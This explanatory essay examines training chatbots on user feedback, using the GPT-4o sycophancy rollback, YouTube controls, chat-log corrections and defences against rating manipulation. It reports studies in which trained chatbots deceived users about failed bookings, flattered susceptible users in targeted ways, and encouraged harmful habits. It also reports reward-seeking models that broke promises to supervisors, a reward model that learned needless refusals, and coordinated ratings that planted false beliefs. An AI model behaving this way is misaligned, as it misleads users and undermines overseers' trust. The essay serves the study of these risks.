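The case has become a standard warning about training on users' approval, and parts of the story are better supported than others:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | OpenAI states this as fact |
| The combined changes weakened the primary reward signal | OpenAI believes this |
| Users' feedback amplified the flattery | OpenAI considers this likely |
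| The culprit was too much weight on conversations that users had liked | Hill and Valentino-DeVries report this as the conclusion of OpenAI's teams |
| The update would have been fine without the thumbs data | Neither account offers a test |

To test the last claim, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models. It may have something close to this comparison, since it tests adjustments separately, but its two accounts don't report one. The fact that each change "looked beneficial" is weak evidence, because a change could have increased flattery without the launch tests detecting it. OpenAI also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

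ChatGPT was already flattering people before the update. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version flatter people.

The thumbs data may not have been entirely new, however. In its first account, OpenAI described the data as something it already used in training, but in its second it said the April update introduced "an additional reward signal" based on it. Both could be true if the update used the ratings in a new way, and earlier uses might then have contributed to the March version too. Users' approval probably made the model more sycophantic, but we can't say by how much.

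It is also hard to tell how much harm the April update caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. But the update was live for only a few days, and Altman had begun receiving strange emails from users in March, so most of these cases probably involved other versions.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It planned to keep learning from users' feedback, but with more weight on their long-term satisfaction.

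In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated people less, and some users complained that it was colder. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet a target like that by making the model more useful or more flattering, so it still had a commercial reason to favour flattering versions like HH.

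### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube users can dislike a video, delete it from their history, or choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from a menu. These signals change what YouTube recommends to that user, as a personal model would. The available tests don't show whether they also affect recommendations for everyone else.

*Meager and inadequate* describes a large experiment in which Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested these controls with volunteers in 2022. The volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal in each group. In the control group it sent nothing, much like a sham update. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube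 recommended later. They counted the later video as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar.

Among the video pairs that Mozilla's assistants checked, the rate of bad recommendations was 39 per cent in the control group and 22 per cent with the most effective signal, according to Tubefilter, a news site about online video. Tubefilter mistakenly describes these figures as shares of participants. Mozilla had used a model to choose the pairs, which it calls "high-risk". It estimates that about 2.3 per cent of all recommendations in the control group were bad.

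In August 2022, Liu, Wu and Resnick ran a more controlled test with 140 simulated users, reported in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). Each simulated user watched 40 videos on a topic, such as the political left or the alt-right, and then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of that topic. The researchers checked the top ten homepage recommendations before and after.

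| Signal | Mozilla: bad recommendations among checked pairs | Mozilla: share prevented | Liu, Wu and Resnick: change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – | +32% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% | −88% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% | −45% for watched videos, −30% for recommended ones |
| Remove from history | 28% | 29% | −77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% | −49% |

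"Not interested" was the least effective signal in Mozilla's experiment and the most effective in the simulation, where it cut videos on the chosen topics from 57 of 200 homepage recommendations to 7. The simulated users clicked it repeatedly on the same topic and watched nothing in between, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube normally. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that what people watched afterwards may have justified some similar recommendations, and that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. Each click could therefore be a weak signal that adds up to a large effect after 40.

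None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations that the simulated users saw beside a video. Mozilla's volunteers also had somewhat less influence there than on the homepage. This is understandable, since YouTube can base these recommendations on the video being watched. In the simulation, that video always came from the list of videos on the unwanted topic.

"Don't recommend channel" comes closest to a command whose result users can check. In Mozilla's control group, about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button reduced this to about 0.1 per cent, so it usually worked but apparently not always. For the simulated users, it removed the chosen channels almost completely, and most of the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels.

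### What YouTube's users noticed

In Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, even the weakest control prevented about a tenth of the bad recommendations that Mozilla checked. The report therefore overstates when it says people are "right" to feel that the controls don't change their recommendations at all, though people could easily have missed an effect that small.

If the percentages in the table also apply to ordinary recommendations, of which 2.3 per cent are bad, "Don't recommend channel" would cut that share to about 1.3 per cent. A user would have to check about 2,800 recommendations before using the button and 2,800 afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula used earlier for comparing two versions of a model. With "Not interested", she would need to check around 50,000 each time, though she would notice every unwanted video that came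 back.

Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed American adults who used YouTube. People who had used the buttons to avoid unwanted videos rated their effectiveness from 1 to 5. "Don't recommend channel" averaged 4.1, deleting from history 3.8, "Not interested" 3.4 and disliking 2.5. They note that this ranking doesn't match their simulation, where "Not interested" worked best. But it's fairly close to Mozilla's ranking, which came from people using YouTube in the ordinary way, so the survey respondents may have had a reasonable idea of which buttons worked best for them. Mozilla's volunteers, who had joined a project called RegretsReporter, were probably more dissatisfied than most users.

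Many people never send these signals. In the survey, 44 per cent didn't know that "Not interested" existed, and about 65 per cent didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla found that people with its one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people clicked very often. When Mozilla left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the difference was about as large in proportion and was significant.

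### Corrections in chat logs

Chatbot users give feedback by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and also by writing messages such as "that's wrong" or "I asked for a table", which can indicate what the model should change. Researchers can study these written corrections in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the website behind Chatbot Arena, which many people visit to test models.

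Estimates of how often people correct a chatbot depend heavily on what counts as a correction. For *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled 17 per cent as negative about the previous answer, 1 per cent as positive, and 82 per cent as expressing no clear opinion. Most of that last group were new requests.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read a small sample of 109 conversations themselves and found far more feedback. It appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages from WildChat and 43 of the 74 from LMSYS. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, whereas the language model in *WildReward* was told to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong.

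People in the teaching experiments described earlier gave mostly positive ratings, but the written feedback in these logs is overwhelmingly negative, probably because users who are happy with an answer usually move on to their next question.

The corrections are also hard to find automatically. Liu, Zhang and Choi wrote an improved prompt for GPT-4o-mini and compared its labels with their own. When the model judged every message in a conversation, its precision was 61 per cent and its recall 36 per cent, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback. Human labellers didn't fully agree with one another either (Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The larger model in *WildReward* seemed to do better in a manual check of 200 messages.

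Praise can be a bad training signal even when it is correctly identified. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, and that some LMSYS users praised it to encourage it to go further.

### Whether training on the logs helps

Liu, Zhang and Choi tried several ways of training two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on this feedback. One method used only approval and disapproval, pushing the model towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. The others had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests where the user had complained, either with or without seeing the complaint. Two benchmarks then scored the models: MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones.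 These are the results for the WildChat data:

| | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Approval and disapproval only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which doesn't require corrections from users. Showing that model the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the detailed ones. On WildBench, new answers to randomly chosen requests worked even better than new answers to the requests that drew complaints.

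A complaint often adds something that wasn't in the original request. Suppose a user asks for a plot, then asks for a label on the y-axis. If training pairs her first request with a labelled plot, the model learns to guess what people have left unsaid. That may help when a request is vague, but Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that it could make a model follow clear instructions less closely, which would explain the results on WildBench.

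Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid having to classify feedback. They use the model's own reaction to the user's next message. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that she wanted only YES or NO. The program goes back over the original answer and calculates, for each word:

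training signal = log(probability after seeing the objection ÷ probability before)

If adding the objection to the model's input lowers the probability of "water" from 40 to 4 per cent, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in such answers. "YES" keeps a high probability, so the model learns which part of the answer was wrong. An unrelated follow-up should barely change most probabilities, so the model should learn very little from it.

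Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The table shows three of their benchmarks, which test general answer quality (AlpacaEval), following instructions (IFEval) and difficult mathematics and coding (Arena-Hard):

| | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
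| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, but they appear in two families of models, and only one score in the table fell. The answers in the logs came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. Training on complaints about their own answers might work better. But these are benchmark scores, and the GPT-4o update had also done well on OpenAI's automatic tests before users complained about it.

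### A few hundred labels about refusals

Peng and colleagues used the logs to train a reward model, which predicts how satisfied a user would be with an answer. A company can use these predictions as the reward when training a chatbot. The researchers sorted feedback into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and discarded messages that remained neutral. This left about 186,000 labelled answers. On standard tests, the model was roughly as good as reward models trained on people's direct comparisons of answers. With the same amount of data, the model did better when the feedback came from ten times as many users.

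Some of the complaints were about refusals that had been justified. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for these and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3 per cent of the data. They also trained a version without this step and tested both on pairs of answers where the better one was known:

| How often the reward model preferred the better answer | Without the corrected labels | With them |
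|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests, where the better answer was a refusal | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary requests, where the better answer was a helpful one | 97.0% | 72.0% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise that the reward model improved on sensitive requests, but the same labels made it much worse on ordinary ones, presumably because it now favoured needless refusals. So few labels probably had such a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that refusals made up less than 1 per cent of the answers they sampled from WildChat, so a few hundred complaints could account for much of what the reward model learned about refusing.

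## Simulations of manipulated users and hostile feedback

Correcting a few hundred labels made Peng and colleagues' reward model favour needless refusals, although nobody intended harm. Feedback could do more damage if a model learned to manipulate its raters, or if some raters tried to manipulate the model. Small laboratory studies with honest volunteers can't show either, and testing them on the public would be unethical. Researchers therefore rely on simulations, in which a language model often plays the user and rates the answers.

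### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, to win approval in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to carry on gambling or drinking, for example, and likes to hear that this is fine | To encourage the habit |
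| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, and enjoys it in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round, the chatbot held conversations and a second language model rated them from 1 to 10 as the user might. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and started the next round with the new version. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when they trained Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

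At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy simulation with a mixture of susceptible users and others. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

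A simple inequality shows why this happens. Suppose flattery gains G points with a susceptible user and loses L points with anyone else. If p is the chance that the current user is susceptible, flattery pays when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

If flattery gains the chatbot 4 units of reward with a susceptible user and loses it 6 with anyone else, it raises the expected reward only when the probability that the user is susceptible is above 0.6. Flattering a random user therefore lowers the expected reward when 2% of users are susceptible, but notes that identify those users can push the probability close to 1. The notes don't have to mention gullibility. In one variant, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster.

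### When the model can't tell users apart

A model often has no such notes. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users, with the users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in half of the posts.

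Before this training, the model told 34 per cent of the blamed posters that they weren't in the wrong. The figure stayed at 34 to 36 per cent after training without any validation-seekers, but rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in their share. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong hardly helped posters, as the figure rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

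The model could still distinguish the two kinds of post. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a standard formula:

discrimination = z(share of blameless posters cleared) − z(share of blamed posters cleared)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The original model cleared 61 per cent of blameless posters and 34 per cent of blamed ones, so its discrimination was 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69. A model with the same discrimination that cleared half of the blamed posters would clear about three-quarters of the blameless ones. The trained models roughly followed this pattern, so they had become more likely to clear posters of both kinds without becoming worse at telling them apart.

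L in the inequality was presumably small. The model rarely challenged users, so training provided little evidence about which of them would have preferred to be challenged.

When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, the flattery became targeted, as in the therapy setting. The model cleared at least 96 per cent of posters who wanted validation, whether or not readers had blamed them. When posters had other goals and readers had blamed them, it cleared them less often than the original model did.

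### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to each round. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks, so a company that relied on those scores would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones it missed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from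 booking at all. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had told it that hiding an error counted as deception.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and none at all when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks also failed to detect the extra leniency. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would include two of them on average, with a 13 per cent chance of including none. Testers would have to look for such users deliberately, and might not think to check for a trait such as liking red.

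Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't solve the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasons before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What simulated users leave out

The researchers built susceptible users into these simulations, so the results show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The 2 per cent result makes this limitation less serious, because a few people in a hundred would plausibly reward bad advice.

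Simulated users also never find out later that the chatbot misled them. A real traveller would discover at the airport that she had no ticket, but conversations in the booking setting ended after two exchanges. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how well crude lies work. It could also understate slower kinds of manipulation, because training over conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show much.

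Real ratings are also messier. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot already in public use, reports several problems with thumbs data:

- Users often didn't rate a clarifying question but did rate the final answer. A model that predicted their ratings therefore preferred long answers to questions.
- People tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictions also favoured flattery.
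- The balance of positive and negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model could predict ratings from the type of request without judging the answer.

The developers used these predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers and decided against training on them directly. A simulated user that rates every conversation by the same instructions has none of these habits.

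There is some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead the people evaluating their factual answers and code. Those people were evaluators, though, not users with a personal stake in the advice.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what earns a high score and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs, usually rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model usually acts like a well-behaved one.

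Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, saying that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the code.

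grader gap = how often the style appears when the grader likes it − how often it appears when the grader dislikes it

The documents had to include someone whose preferences conflicted with the grader's. If they had mentioned only the grader, the model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing and changed its style to help those users.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task.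 The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when the documents said honesty earned reward, so a test that obviously graded honesty would have made it look safer.

The method seems to measure what it should. The grader gap was larger for two models that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests, rising from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. But the trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and it was weak or uncertain in some of the coding tests.

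The grader in these documents was also an automatic code marker rather than users. If a company trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, its users become part of the grader, and a reward-seeking model would try to get high ratings from them even when doing so conflicts with their interests. The false booking confirmations are an example of that conflict, though a chatbot could learn to give them without any concept of a grader.

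### Two hundred accounts among a million users

Some users may also try to change a shared model for everybody else. They can have a great deal of influence because most people never rate anything. Suppose that a chatbot has a million users, of whom 10,000 rate one answer each, while 200 coordinated accounts rate 50 answers each:

| | Ordinary ratings | Coordinated ratings | Coordinated share |
|---|---|---|---|
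| No limit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| One rating per account | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| One rating per account, on a topic that attracts 1% of ordinary ratings | 100 | 200 | 67% |

Without a limit on ratings per account, 0.02 per cent of users supply half of the training signal. A limit of one rating per account cuts their share to about 2 per cent overall, but they can still dominate a topic that few other people rate.

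Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether ratings alone could change what a model treats as true. Their simulated attacker could choose what to ask and how to rate the answers but couldn't write the answers or edit the training data directly. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. After training, a small open model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51 to 65 per cent of two-option questions, up from 5 per cent. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities wouldn't have revealed the problem.

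The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings don't cancel hostile ones because most ordinary ratings concern other things. Even with the limit, the 200 accounts in the example could supply twice those 100 hostile ratings, so reducing their share to 2 per cent might not be enough.

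The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Its answers then mostly left out the false claims about the animal and the news, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, only 16 per cent of its answers were false. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions. With a second training method, the effect on the invented animal was much smaller, at 11 per cent on two-option questions and 5 per cent on open-ended ones. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that these small open models lacked. The experiments show that feedback can plant false claims and bad habits, but they don't establish how many accounts it would take to do this to a large chatbot.

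### Defences and their costs

Limiting each account's ratings makes manipulation harder because a group has to run more accounts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates that maintaining accounts is the main cost of manipulating Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate one another's corrections to posts. But a limit also makes individual accounts harder to detect. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) spread the same manipulated ratings over different numbers of accounts. When the accounts weren't reused, their detector did no better than chance at telling them from honest ones (0.500, where 1 is perfect). With heavy reuse, it reached 0.797.

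Guo and colleagues first look for distortion in the overall distribution of ratings. If a group replaces pairs of three-star ratings with a one-star and a five-star rating, the average stays the same but the spread changes, and their method detects this well. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide less information because they have only two values, so the share of thumbs-up determines the spread.

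Community Notes also recalculates its results without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. In the example without a limit, that would remove about 10 of the 10,200 raters and leave the group with 49 per cent of the ratings. Another rule requires support from raters on both sides of the system's main division of opinion. In a simulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters had to make up about 20 per cent of all raters to completely suppress the notes they targeted.

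A system can also give less weight to unreliable raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested this on real ratings, after changing the votes of 1,000 of the 172,780 active raters to be partisan, random or always approving. The method gave these raters an average weight of 0.48, compared with 1.00 for honest raters. They weren't coordinating, and a coordinated group that behaved normally on most topics would presumably be harder to spot.

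Asking a random sample of users for ratings may be the most promising approach. If the company in the example asked 1 per cent of its users, it would reach about two of the 200 coordinated accounts. If both replied, along with one in five of the other users asked, the two accounts would supply 0.1 per cent of the ratings. *Gaming Consensus* calculates that sampling at this rate makes manipulation a hundred times as expensive, but warns that some defences slow the system down. Sampling also provides fewer ratings on rare topics, where the company may need them most.

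The way a company combines ratings also affects whether a user can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five people rate how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Four answer 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the fifth wants 8. If she answers honestly, the average is 4.8, but she can raise it to 5.2 by answering 10. The median is 4 either way, so exaggerating gains her nothing.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing training method in the worst case. They also prove that, with k raters, a method that removes every incentive to lie can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a method nobody can gain from deceiving must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same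 two options.

The proposed method takes a median and removes most of the incentive to lie, under extra assumptions about how freely the model's behaviour can vary. It has to estimate each person's preferences separately, and quadrupling the ratings per person roughly halves the remaining incentive. This conflicts with limiting each person to one rating.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) discards the comparisons that would do the most damage if somebody had reversed them. These are comparisons between very different answers, so a company can find them without knowing who is hostile. But many of them will be honest and informative, and discarding them biases the model even when nobody is attacking it. A gentler version of the method keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

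### Containing the damage or sharing the checks

Personal models would largely solve the problem of the 200 accounts, because each account could spoil only its own model. But a personal model learns from one person's approval, so if she rewards bad advice, nobody else's ratings can outweigh hers. Williams and colleagues expect personal models to worsen the targeting they found. The company would also have a million models to test, and its users would have trouble noticing gradual changes themselves.

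A shared model gets more outside checking if everyone sees the same behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, partly because so many people encountered the flattery and complained. The therapy chatbot was also a shared model, but its notes allowed it to treat 2 per cent of users differently, so the other 98 per cent would have had nothing to complain about.

| | Whom hostile ratings can affect | Who is likely to see learned flattery |
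|---|---|---|
| Personal model | The rater | The user who rewards it |
| Shared model that can't tell users apart | Everybody | Everybody |
| Shared model with notes on each user | Everybody | Mainly the users who reward it |

The last row includes a chatbot that remembers its users and trains on everyone's ratings. It has the wide exposure of a shared model, but its failures can be visible only to the user affected, as with a personal model.

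One compromise would be to let personal models change only what users can easily judge, such as the language or length of a reply. The shared model would still handle facts and safety, and every personal update would have to pass the same hidden tests, including conversations with susceptible users. None of these studies tried this. Tone would be difficult because a reply can be warm and still tell a user that she is wrong, but a model that learns warmth from her approval may also learn not to correct her.
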